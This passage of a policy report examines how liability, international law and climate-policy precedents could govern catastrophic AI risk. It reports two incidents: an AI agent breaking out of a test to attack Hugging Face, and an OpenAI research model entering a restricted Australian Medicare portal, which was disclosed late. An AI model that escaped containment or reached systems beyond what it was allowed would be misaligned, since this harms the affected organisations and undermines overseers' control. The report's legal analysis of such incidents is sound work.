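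Such a rule might cover cases like the attack on Hugging Face. Ordinary damages would reflect the cost of investigating and repairing a break-in, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. Punitive damages could reflect the harm a more capable system might have done in the same way.

But the court would have to estimate how many near misses there are for each disaster, which is the same measurement problem the regulator faces. If the true figure were 1,000, the right damages would be $5 billion instead of $50 billion. American courts also limit punitive damages. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. An award of $50 billion for an incident that did $1 million of harm would be 50,000 times the compensation. Legislators might have to replace the courts' awards with a fixed schedule of penalties.

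Bornstein and Bedi also mention a deposit that a developer would pay in advance and get back with interest if its model caused no safety problems within a set period. The government would hold the money even if the company went bankrupt, and could require a deposit for every frontier model without anyone having to win a lawsuit. The size of the deposit would limit how much it deterred, and Google could raise a large deposit more easily than a new company could.

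Near-miss damages and deposits both give developers a reason to hide incidents, and regulators currently depend on developers to report what their systems do. A law could reduce that temptation by charging much less for incidents that developers report promptly than for those that someone else discovers.

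## The legal duty to prevent harm across borders

Taxes and liability rules protect people abroad only if the country that hosts the developers chooses to adopt them. International law may already limit that choice. States have long accepted that they must not let anyone use their territory to do serious harm in another state. Courts developed this duty mostly in disputes about pollution, and some lawyers argue that it now requires governments to regulate advanced AI.

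### From a smelter to the climate

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted across the border and damaged farms and forests in the American state of Washington. Canada and the United States referred the dispute to a tribunal, which awarded compensation and limited the smelter's emissions. The tribunal held Canada responsible even though a private company owned the smelter. In its final decision in 1941, it declared that no state may permit such injury to another's territory if the harm is of "serious consequence" and the evidence is "clear and convincing".

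The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, stated the duty more broadly in the Corfu Channel case of 1949. Two British warships had hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors had died. The Court found that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, because a state may not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights.

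The 1992 Rio Declaration applies the rule to environmental damage in other states and in areas that belong to no state. It also contains the best-known version of the *precautionary principle*, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised the UN General Assembly that states must prevent significant harm to the climate, even where nobody can say how much of it each state has caused. Some governments had argued that climate change did not clearly fit the rule, because the harm comes from all countries' emissions together rather than from a single source. The opinion is not binding, but Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) describes it as authoritative guidance on states' existing obligations. Gilbert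 + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* adds that states owe this duty to the international community as a whole, so a state can object to a breach without being specially injured. Both findings would help anyone applying the rule to AI, since several states may contribute to a dangerous race and every state would be exposed to the result.

### What due diligence requires

The rule requires a state to act with *due diligence*, using all the means reasonably available to prevent harm across its border. If harm occurs anyway, the state has not necessarily broken the rule. Suppose a chemical plant explodes and poisons a river shared with another country. If the state had licensed the plant, inspected it and enforced its regulations, it may have met its duty despite the accident. If it had no inspectors, it probably broke the rule.

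A government therefore needs laws, procedures and enforcement that cover private companies as well as public bodies. According to the International Court of Justice, how much it must do depends on several things:

- how likely the harm is and how serious it would be, taken together
- what scientists know, which governments have a duty to find out
- which technologies could reduce the risk, and at what cost
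- how much money and expertise the state has

A remote chance of an enormous disaster can therefore call for great care. The Court called the standard for climate change "stringent", partly because the IPCC had established the risk beyond dispute. Nobody has evidence that strong about AI, but the United States and China could hardly plead ignorance, because they have most of the expertise and could require their developers to disclose what they know.

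The Court's judgments also set out steps for a government to follow when somebody plans a risky project:

1. The government checks whether the project could do significant harm in another state.
2. If it could, the government requires an *environmental impact assessment*, a study of the likely effects, before work starts.
3. If the study confirms the risk, the government notifies the states that might suffer and consults them about precautions.
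4. Once the project is running, the government keeps monitoring its effects.

Each country decides what an assessment must contain, and the states that receive notice have no veto. The Court still enforces these duties. In 2010 it found that Uruguay had not given proper notice before authorising pulp mills on a river it shares with Argentina, although it found no unlawful pollution. In 2015 it found that Costa Rica should have assessed the effects of a road beside a border river, even though Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant harm.

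Before a developer trained or tested an AI system, a government would have to assess how the system could harm people in other countries. Notifying nearly 200 states about every training run would be unworkable. For greenhouse gases, the International Court of Justice accepts general assessments that cover many activities, with separate ones for particularly significant projects. A similar division would suit AI, with individual assessments only for the most capable systems and the riskiest tests.

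### Whether the duty covers AI at all

The Court developed these steps for environmental harm, which would not ordinarily include a cyberattack on a hospital. A more natural source for an AI rule is the 2001 articles on hazardous activities by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. They cover harm to people and property as well as the environment, and they expressly include activities with a low probability of causing disastrous harm.

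But the Commission's articles apply only to activities that may do harm through their "physical consequences". The Commission wanted to leave out the effects of economic policy, such as when one country's interest rates hurt another's exporters. According to its commentary, the harm has to arise from the physical nature of the activity. A stockpile of weapons qualifies because it might explode by accident, but not because somebody might use the weapons in a war. By that reasoning, the articles would cover a fire at a data centre near a border, but probably not a model trained there that later helped somebody make a virus. An AI system that opened the gates of a foreign dam is a harder case, because the flood would be physical but the activity that caused it would be computation. Governments have never turned the articles into a treaty, so a court could apply the duty more broadly, but a state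 resisting the duty would cite this limit.

The Corfu Channel rule covers any act, physical or not, that violates another state's rights, but only if the state whose territory is used knows about it. Albania must have known about mines in its own waters, whereas a government may not know what an AI agent is doing in one of the country's many data centres. Governments also disagree about whether the rule binds them when the harm travels through computer networks. In 2015 a UN group of government experts listed the rule among voluntary norms of responsible behaviour.

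A lawyer could instead argue for a broader reading of the environmental rule. In 1996 the Court wrote that the environment represents "the very health of human beings", including future generations. On that view, an engineered pandemic might count as environmental harm, but the theft of a database would not.

### The argument from the right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, rely on human rights law, which protects life whatever threatens it. Their argument has four steps:

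1. Precaution is a general principle of international law and applies outside environmental law.
2. Human extinction through AI would be a grave and irreversible harm, and its likelihood is uncertain, so the principle applies to it.
3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats, as well as not to kill them.
4. States must therefore regulate AI without waiting for proof of the danger.

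Druzin and colleagues cite evidence for and against treating precaution as a general legal principle. In support, they point to treaties on the climate, the oceans, biodiversity and chemicals, and to European Union courts that apply precaution to public health and consumer safety. But they also cite a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel, which noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, whom they also cite, concluded in 2007 that precaution applied only to the environment in general international law.

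In 2025, the International Court of Justice treated the precautionary principle as a guide to interpreting other rules and as part of the due diligence states owe in preventing environmental harm. On that view, precaution affects how carefully a state must perform an existing duty but does not create a new one. This weakens the first step but does not defeat the argument, because the right to life could supply the duty.

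Even if precaution does not oblige states to act, it may help them defend doing so, for example if a country banned imports of a risky AI product and the exporting country complained under trade law. In a 2001 case about asbestos, WTO judges accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists when it sets health policy. Druzin and colleagues expect the same reasoning to support restrictions on AI.

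Druzin and colleagues accept that scientists disagree about whether AI threatens extinction at all, not only about how likely it is. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, said that a Californian safety bill would force developers into "speculative fiction". But the law does not require much evidence. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". Small island states had long objected to demands for more proof of climate change. Vanuatu's ambassador told negotiators in 1991, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

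The evidence has become stronger since Druzin and colleagues wrote. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, a government would struggle to deny the plausible indications that developers can lose control of an AI agent. It could still argue that an AI agent breaking out of a test is a long way from one causing human extinction.

**Does the right to life require protection from distant threats?** The main treaty on this right is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor it, wrote in 2019 that states must guard against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, even if nobody has died. Druzin and colleagues add that the European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar duty in cases about a rubbish tip, a reservoir and a natural disaster. Human rights law does not bind companies directly, but it requires states to regulate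 those whose activities endanger life.

The European Court applies a stricter test when somebody complains that the police failed to protect a particular person. It asks whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk". Druzin and colleagues think this test is too narrow for dangers to society at large, and they are probably right, but the case law is less favourable than they suggest. In 1997 the Court rejected a complaint from people living near a Swiss nuclear power station because they had not shown that the danger was serious, specific and imminent, although that case concerned their right to a hearing.

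Druzin and colleagues also cite a case that Torres Strait Islanders brought against Australia, because the Human Rights Committee considered threats from rising seas 10 to 15 years in the future. But the Committee found that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to home and culture, not their right to life, partly because there was still time to protect them. A court could likewise reason that a state still had time to protect people from AI until a catastrophe began.

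**Courts disagree on whether a state owes this duty to people abroad.** The Covenant protects people within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction, which does not obviously cover an Australian endangered by a Californian developer. Druzin and colleagues rely on a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which found that states can be responsible when activities on their territory cause significant damage to people abroad. The European Court of Human Rights declined to go that far in 2024, when six young Portuguese people tried to sue 32 other countries over climate change. The International Court of Justice left the question open in 2025.

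Whether the United States has a duty to protect people abroad hardly matters for the risk of human extinction. It owes that duty to people in its own territory, and any rule that saved them from extinction would save everyone else too. The question matters much more for smaller disasters, which could do all their damage in other countries.

Existing cases require governments to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, but leave them considerable freedom over the details. Druzin and colleagues do not specify what AI rules should contain. They want developers to have to prove that a product is safe before selling it, because developers hold most of the information. But they concede that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks enough international support, and in 2010 the Court refused to infer it from a precautionary approach. Their argument therefore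 makes a good case for a working system of supervision but a much weaker one for banning or limiting any particular kind of AI.

### Sunstein's objection

The best-known criticism of precaution comes from Cass Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear* (2005), which argues that every option carries some risk, so a principle that forbids risky options forbids all of them, including doing nothing. A strong precautionary principle would forbid a government from slowing AI down, because people may die of diseases that AI could have helped to cure. It would also forbid doing nothing, because people may lose control of AI.

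This objection mostly does not apply to the Rio version, which rules out only scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay and asks for cost-effective measures. It applies more strongly to the claim that precaution obliges governments to act. John McGinnis, an American law professor whom Druzin and colleagues quote, argues that regulation aimed at existential risk from AI should wait until regulators know more, because the benefits of AI are certain while experts do not agree that the risk exists.

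Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein himself makes an exception for catastrophes. Under his "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", if a risk is potentially catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability, regulators may insist on a large margin of safety, provided they achieve it in the least costly way. This narrower rule avoids most of the paralysis, because the usual side effects of regulation, such as slower growth, are not catastrophes.

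About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in 600,000 more deaths. If the delay also lowered the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10,000, it would save an expected 800,000 of the world's 8 billion people. On those figures, the delay would save more lives than it lost. It would not if it lowered the chance by only 1 in 20,000, and nobody can estimate the risk precisely enough to know which figure is right. Sunstein's rule favours the delay in both cases because extinction is the worst outcome. People who worry about fat-tailed risks will find that reasonable, but it depends on values as much as on evidence.

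The narrower Anti-Catastrophe Principle stops working when both options could end in catastrophe. A government may believe that if it slows down, a hostile rival will win the race and dominate the world, or that only advanced AI could stop an engineered pandemic. Officials then still have to compare the two dangers. The principle is more useful for precautions that are unlikely to cause a catastrophe themselves, such as incident reporting, secure test environments and independent evaluation.

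### Proving a breach before it is too late

A state seeking compensation must show that another state caused its loss. The International Court of Justice recognised that this is difficult for climate change, because gases from every country mix in the air. It may be easier for AI in some cases, since a few countries host nearly all the frontier developers and investigators can use computer logs to trace an attack to one system. But the developer usually holds the logs, and if a criminal modifies a published model, the harm has several causes. The injured state would also have to show that better supervision would probably have prevented the harm. If the developer's engineers had missed the fault, the host government could argue that its inspectors would have missed it too.

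No court could award compensation after human extinction, so the law would have to act before the harm occurred. There is some precedent in a 2001 case, in which Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop Britain from opening a nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea. The Tribunal did not stop the plant, but it ordered the two governments to exchange information about the risks and cooperate on ways to deal with them. A similar order about a frontier AI system would give other countries information they now lack, although it would not delay the system.

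The larger obstacle is getting the right countries into court. Neither the United States nor China has accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Druzin and colleagues favour human rights law partly because its tribunals can already hear complaints. But the United States, which has joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, does not let individuals take complaints to the Human Rights Committee, and China has signed the Covenant without ratifying it.

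The UN General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on what states must do about AI, as it did on climate change. The Court does not need states' consent to give one. The opinion would not be binding, but it could settle whether the duty to prevent harm extends to AI, which would give negotiators of a new treaty an agreed place to start.

### A test case: the Medicare breach

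On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI told the responsible agency on 10 September, 84 days later, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model accessed both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026), and OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached individual records. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised. Albanese described the breach in a speech at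 the UN and complained to Sam Altman about the late disclosure.

No court has ruled on the breach. The analysis below is this report's own application of the rules to these facts.

Australia's claim would be against the United States, where OpenAI is based. The breach would count as the American government's own act only if officials had directed or controlled it, and nothing in these reports suggests that they did. Australia would have to argue instead that the United States failed to exercise due diligence.

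The damage was probably too small to be of "serious consequence". But the duty to prevent harm depends on how great the risk was beforehand, and an agent that can enter a restricted government portal might have reached patients' records or a hospital's systems. Australia could argue that American law should have made OpenAI assess that possibility before it gave the agent internet access. The United States could reply that hacking is already a crime there, but that reply is weak because a law that punishes deliberate hacking does not require developers to contain their agents. The pledges in the White House Accord were voluntary and came three months after the breach.

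Still, neither the environmental rules nor the Commission's 2001 articles clearly cover a breach like this one. The Corfu Channel rule would fit better, but only if American officials knew, or must have known, what was happening. On the reported facts, Australia would probably lose a claim for damages. Its complaint about the 84 days is stronger on policy grounds, though there is also little law on that point.

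Australia needed a duty to report accidents, like the one governments created after Chernobyl. The duty to notify before a planned activity would not have helped, because nobody could have predicted which country the agent would enter. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

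| | Nuclear accident under the convention | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| **Who gives notice?** | The government of the country where the accident happened | The developer |
| **How soon?** | "Forthwith" | After 84 days |
| **What triggers the duty?** | A release of radioactive material that could affect safety in another country | No agreed trigger |
| **What must the notice contain?** | The time, place, nature and likely cause of the accident, and how the release may spread | No agreed contents |

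An AI convention on this model would need two deadlines, one for the developer to tell its own government and one for that government to tell the country affected. Both would have to start from the discovery of an incident, since nobody can report an incident before noticing it. But a developer could then avoid the duty by not looking for incidents, so the convention would also have to require developers to monitor their agents and keep records.

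Monitoring by the developer matters more for AI than for reactors because other countries have fewer ways to detect an incident themselves. Swedish instruments detected radiation from Chernobyl within two days, but an AI agent that copies a few files may leave no sign that its victim recognises. The government receiving a warning also has to be ready. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra. The nuclear convention requires each member to name a contact point that is available at all times.

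The nuclear convention has weaknesses that an AI version should not copy. It does not cover near misses that release nothing across a border, although AI regulators would learn most from such incidents. It also lets countries choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and governments would surely want the same exception for military AI. But countries negotiated the convention quickly, partly because none had to close a reactor to comply. An AI version would likewise let developers train their next model, so it may be one of the few binding rules that the United States and China could accept soon.

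## Who pays, who decides and how the comparison works in public debate

Reporting accidents costs a government little, so most states could accept the same duty to report them. Slowing development, testing models and inspecting data centres would cost far more, and governments would argue about who should pay, as they have in climate negotiations for more than thirty years.

### Common but differentiated responsibilities

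Under the 1992 climate convention, countries have *common but differentiated responsibilities*. All must help protect the climate, but rich countries must do more and act first. The justification is that rich countries caused most of the problem and have more money and technology to deal with it. Blomquist and colleagues quote an estimate that countries of the global North have used more than three times their share of what the atmosphere can safely absorb. The poorest tenth of the world's people have produced less than 1% of carbon dioxide emissions.

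The two justifications can give different answers. The United States has produced about a quarter of all the carbon dioxide ever emitted from fossil fuels and China about 15%, but China now emits more than twice as much each year. The Paris Agreement left the matter open. Developed countries "should" take the lead in cutting emissions, and the agreement only encourages developing countries to move towards similar targets. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) gives much of the credit for this wording to pressure from India.

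In ReliefWeb's *Whose Responsibility?*, the climate negotiator Wassim Dbouk argues that the International Court of Justice, in its 2025 opinion on climate change, acknowledged both justifications but gave more practical weight to what each state can do now. The court also declined to divide responsibility among particular states, because that would require a case-by-case assessment.

An AI catastrophe has not happened, so there is hardly any past damage to use as a basis for sharing costs, although published models that stay in circulation are a partial exception. Governments would need some other basis, and the choice matters a great deal. The table divides an imaginary $10 billion safety fund in three ways, using rounded figures.

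| Each country pays in proportion to its | United States | China | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of the largest known AI clusters** | $7.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $1 billion |
| **Share of world economic output** | $2.6 billion | $1.7 billion | $5.7 billion |
| **Share of world population** | $0.4 billion | $1.7 billion | $7.9 billion |

Splitting the cost among countries according to their computing power makes those that create the danger pay, as a pollution tax would. Compute is a poor measure of danger, but it may be good enough for sharing a bill, where a mistake costs somebody money but does not let a dangerous system through.

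Negotiators of an AI agreement could not reuse the climate convention's list of rich countries unchanged. The convention treats China as a developing country, so the list would give China lighter duties than Greece or Portugal, even though it is one of the two leading AI powers.

Safety standards also leave less room than emissions targets for treating countries differently. Preventing a catastrophe is a weakest-link problem, so no country that hosts a frontier developer can be exempt. The standard would have to be the same everywhere, though countries could pay different amounts and receive different amounts of help. A uniform standard need not burden poor countries much, because a rule about frontier training requires almost nothing of a country where no one does it.

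Some campaigners make a historical case. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a submission to the UN from a coalition of civil society groups, asks governments to adopt differentiated responsibilities as a "ground norm" for AI. A joint statement with the Global South Alliance, which the African policy group CIPESA (2026) published in July, says that poorer countries have supplied minerals, land, energy, water and badly paid labour for training AI, and have received little in return. This may be a good reason for companies to pay their workers and suppliers more, or for rich countries to fund AI projects in poorer ones, but it does not settle who should pay to prevent loss of control, which is a different harm.

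Dbouk warns that if past emissions stop mattering in climate law, poorer countries' claims for money will look like requests for charity. Their claims over AI would look that way from the start. A stronger argument may be that they now bear a risk they did not agree to. For a country of 200 million people, a 1-in-1,000 chance of human extinction means 200,000 expected deaths, and most of the profit from taking that chance goes to other countries.

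### Complaints about the language of shared problems

BP's advertising popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint in the 2000s, which shifted attention from the company's products to its customers' emissions. Critics fear that calling AI safety a problem for all humanity could have a similar effect. Blomquist and colleagues point out that many people now hold the leading developers and their governments responsible, which gives those few a clear moral reason to act, and that calling safety a global public good could dilute this responsibility. The worry is more serious for AI than for the climate because only a handful of companies train frontier models, while nearly everybody burns some fossil fuel.

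The public-good language might also discourage companies from investing in safety research if they expect to have to share the results with competitors.

Postcolonial critics of climate policy argue that seemingly neutral rules can help powerful countries control weaker ones. For example, a treaty may give every country the same duties even though a few countries caused most of the problem. Blomquist and colleagues also cite an account of the Paris negotiations in which powerful states pushed to weaken the binding duties and transparency rules that mattered most to small, vulnerable ones. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many leaders called vaccines a global public good while rich countries bought most of the early doses. Critics concluded that the phrase draws attention to market failures and away from who gets access.

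AI gives them similar grounds for suspicion. LaForge (2024), in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, reports that 101 of the 109 most important machine-learning models came from the United States, Western Europe or China. According to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the leading countries also dominate standard-setting, while many developing countries have no meaningful part in it.

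Developing countries may also fear that safety rules will keep them poor, as they feared that emissions limits would stop them from industrialising. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, says in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that for them AI is "first and foremost a development issue". Belfield proposes an agreement that would let a country import advanced chips only after inspectors had approved its rules. If the government lacked trained officials, this could delay a university's research for years. Optimists reply that safe AI will eventually make everyone richer, but Blomquist and colleagues do not think governments of poor countries can accept that promise in place of a share in decisions now.

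These critics support safety rules. The Global Digital Justice Forum wants a precautionary approach to all AI development, compulsory risk assessments before high-risk systems are released, and binding standards instead of voluntary pledges. These demands are stricter than anything the White House has asked of American companies. But the harms the Forum cites are mostly ones people already suffer, such as surveillance, discrimination and sexual abuse with faked images.

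The critics' demands conflict with preventing catastrophe mainly over access to AI. The South Centre wants governments to promote open-source AI, and the joint statement asks for a global facility that would give researchers in developing countries computing power. Both measures would be fairly safe for models that translate local languages or identify crop diseases. But publishing a model that could plan cyberattacks would most endanger the countries with the weakest computer defences.

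### Targeted duties, money and a say in the rules

The complaint about diluted blame is a good reason to write specific duties, but it does not show that AI safety is a private matter. A treaty could say that the risk concerns everyone and still require named developers to test their models, their governments to license them, and other countries only to report large data centres. Blomquist and colleagues recommend starting with national and regional rules, partly because responsibility is clearer at those levels. They also advise against negotiating internationally over anything a company could do alone.

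Several proposals for poorer countries combine safety with a share of AI's benefits. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) suggests a single framework for frontier model evaluation and fair access to AI. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, proposes a centre modelled on the UN's Climate Technology Centre and Network, which arranges expert help for developing countries that request it. The South Centre supports a Global Fund on AI and wants developing countries to be able to test and verify AI systems themselves. Training evaluators seems the best use of the initial funding, because it would help a country choose useful products and increase the number of people who can recognise dangerous ones.

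The climate record gives poorer countries reason to doubt such promises. In 2009 rich countries promised $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, but by the OECD's count they first reached that amount in 2022. AI funds would compete for the same shrinking aid budgets. A charge on frontier developers would be more dependable, but the United States would have to agree to it.

Poorer countries would also need bargaining power to get a real say. India could influence the Paris Agreement partly because no climate treaty would work for long without one of the world's largest emitters. Few developing countries have comparable leverage over frontier AI, though they do have markets, minerals, data and votes at the UN. The South Centre wants them to treat training data as a national resource, which would give them something to withhold. The Global Network Initiative's *Can the majority world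 keep up in the AI race?* urges them to agree on common positions before the UN's next AI dialogue in New York in May 2027. They may find it hard to agree on safety, since a country that hopes to host data centres has different interests from one that only buys AI services.

### Advice from people with climate experience

*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay written soon after the pause letter of 2023, uses the history of clean energy to argue for patience. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as they did in 2023. While the technology improved, climate groups hired experts, got to know politicians and drafted policies. They were ready in 2022, when the US Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, with hundreds of billions of dollars for clean energy. The essay recommends building similar organisations for AI before anyone knows which policies they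 will need, seeking small early victories, and forming a broad alliance in which people who worry about spam and people who worry about extinction support each other.

That timetable now looks too slow. The essay placed the serious dangers only in the medium and long run, but three years later an AI system broke out of a test and attacked another company. The advice to build organisations early is still sound, as the ozone convention showed, but how much it helps AI safety depends on whether there are solutions to campaign for. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, thinks that political will is the main obstacle in both fields, and quotes the researcher Buck Shlegeris, who says that about 40 known measures would probably remove much of the risk. If Shlegeris is wrong, and the most capable systems need a method that nobody has found, a campaign could win every vote and still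 have no technical solution to adopt, unlike climate campaigns, which already have solar panels.

In *Notes from the other existential risk*, written in 2026, a climate campaigner describes mistakes that people working on AI safety could avoid. One was to treat 1.5°C of warming as the edge of a cliff. Climate scientists had described many thresholds at different temperatures, so when 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that they had not lost. AI safety advocates could face the same problem if a predicted date for AGI passed uneventfully. The parallel is imperfect because loss of control over AI could be a real cliff, though nobody knows where it is.

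Another mistake was to treat adaptation as surrender. In 1992 Al Gore, then the best-known American politician working on climate change, called faith in adaptation "a kind of laziness". He had changed his mind by 2008, but the campaigner thinks the delay left many vulnerable places with too little money and preparation. People working on AI safety could likewise neglect hospitals' backup systems or defences against engineered viruses because preventing a catastrophe seems more important. As more developers learn to build advanced systems, prevention becomes harder and those defences matter more.

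The campaigner also thinks that many people in the climate movement misjudged China. China refused binding targets for years and helped wreck the Copenhagen climate summit of 2009, but it now makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined. The campaigner suspects that talk of beating China is convenient for American AI companies that want to avoid regulation.

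China's change of course on energy is a good reason not to assume permanent hostility, but it happened partly because China could sell solar panels and import less oil. Restraint in AI offers no such profit yet. China is also still the largest emitter, and the campaigner would not trust it without verification.

Disasters alone have rarely changed climate policy much. The campaigner cites Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and the floods in Pakistan in 2022, and uses the writer Roman Krznaric's explanation that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas ready to replace the old system. On this account, the attack on Hugging Face was a crisis and researchers have plenty of ideas, but AI safety has no mass movement like the school strikes for the climate.

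People are more likely to support a policy that benefits them. An energy researcher writing in Resources, the magazine of the American institute Resources for the Future, notes that coal and gas often have local support despite their pollution because they pay wages and fund schools. The researcher would invest some of the tax revenue from AI in a permanent public fund, as Norway does with oil money, and would plan early for workers who lose their jobs. But the researcher adds that many good climate policies, including carbon prices, have never passed Congress.

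### Objections to using the comparison to persuade

Comparing AI risk to climate change may make AI risk a partisan issue too. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 78% of American Democrats and 23% of Republicans called climate change a major threat to the country. Concern about AI has so far been similar in the two parties. An American conservative who hears that AI risk is "like climate change" may conclude that it is another left-wing cause. Laws backed by only one party can be weakened when the other gains power. No Republican in Congress voted for the Inflation Reduction Act, and in 2025 a Republican Congress cut back many of its clean energy subsidies.

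The ozone layer is a safer example for that audience, because Ronald Reagan's government led the negotiations and the treaty worked. It also avoids the objection that climate diplomacy is a discouraging model, since emissions were still rising three decades after the first treaty. The climate comparison could be very effective in Vanuatu or the Maldives, where people already live with a danger that others create.

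AI safety advocates also cannot point to anything like the scientific consensus on climate change. This seriously weakens their case with governments and courts, which rely on experts, but it may matter less in persuading the public. The campaigner recalls repeating for years that 97% of climate scientists agree, with disappointing results. Bojana Većkalov and colleagues tested that kind of message in 27 countries. They reported in 2024 that it corrected people's beliefs about what scientists think and made them slightly more worried, but did not increase their support for public action.

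The comparison can also start an argument about which danger is more real. The writer in Resources calls AI "climate change on steroids", and people who have spent their careers on the climate may take that to mean their problem matters less. Many safety researchers say that climate change is very unlikely to cause extinction, which can sound like indifference to the people it will kill. Some climate advocates answer that speculation about AI distracts from a disaster that has already begun. The most common reason Americans gave for disagreeing with the 2023 statement on AI extinction was that other problems mattered more, and many named climate change.

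AI safety and climate action compete very little for money. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* points out that cutting emissions means rebuilding much of the world's machinery at a cost of trillions of dollars, and that AI safety measures are trivial by comparison. The two causes could still compete for attention. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with 10,800 people that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2025. Reading about existential risk from AI made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This suggests that concern about one problem need not reduce concern about another, though Hoes and Gilardi did not ask about climate.

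### What surveys have tested

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people who see AI risk compared with climate change or nuclear war have different attitudes from people who don't see the comparison. Claims that either comparison persuades people or puts them off are therefore guesses.

GovAI's *Appendix C*, from a survey of Americans published in 2019, gives average ratings for 15 global risks. Respondents rated the impact of each from 0 (minimal) to 4 (catastrophic).

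| Risk | Average estimate of its likelihood | Average impact rating |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons of mass destruction** | 49% | 3.04 |
| **Harmful consequences of AI** | 45% | 2.29 |
| **Failure to address climate change** | 56% | 2.25 |

Americans rated the potential harm from AI as about as bad as that from a failure to address climate change, and much less bad than that from weapons of mass destruction. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons might therefore make it seem more serious than comparing it to climate change would. But the ratings predate ChatGPT, and a frightening comparison could also make people want to win an arms race.

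The same survey included an experiment on that subject, and GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that most of the messages tested did little to change opinions. The exception was a message about the dangers of an arms race, which reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%. That message described the danger directly, without comparing it to climate change.

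*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about different AI risks on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. An Anthropic survey that the climate campaigner cites had a similar result, with 64% of respondents worried about job losses and 27% about AI escaping control. A campaign about jobs and children might therefore attract more people, but it could produce laws on chatbots and redundancy pay that do not restrict frontier training.
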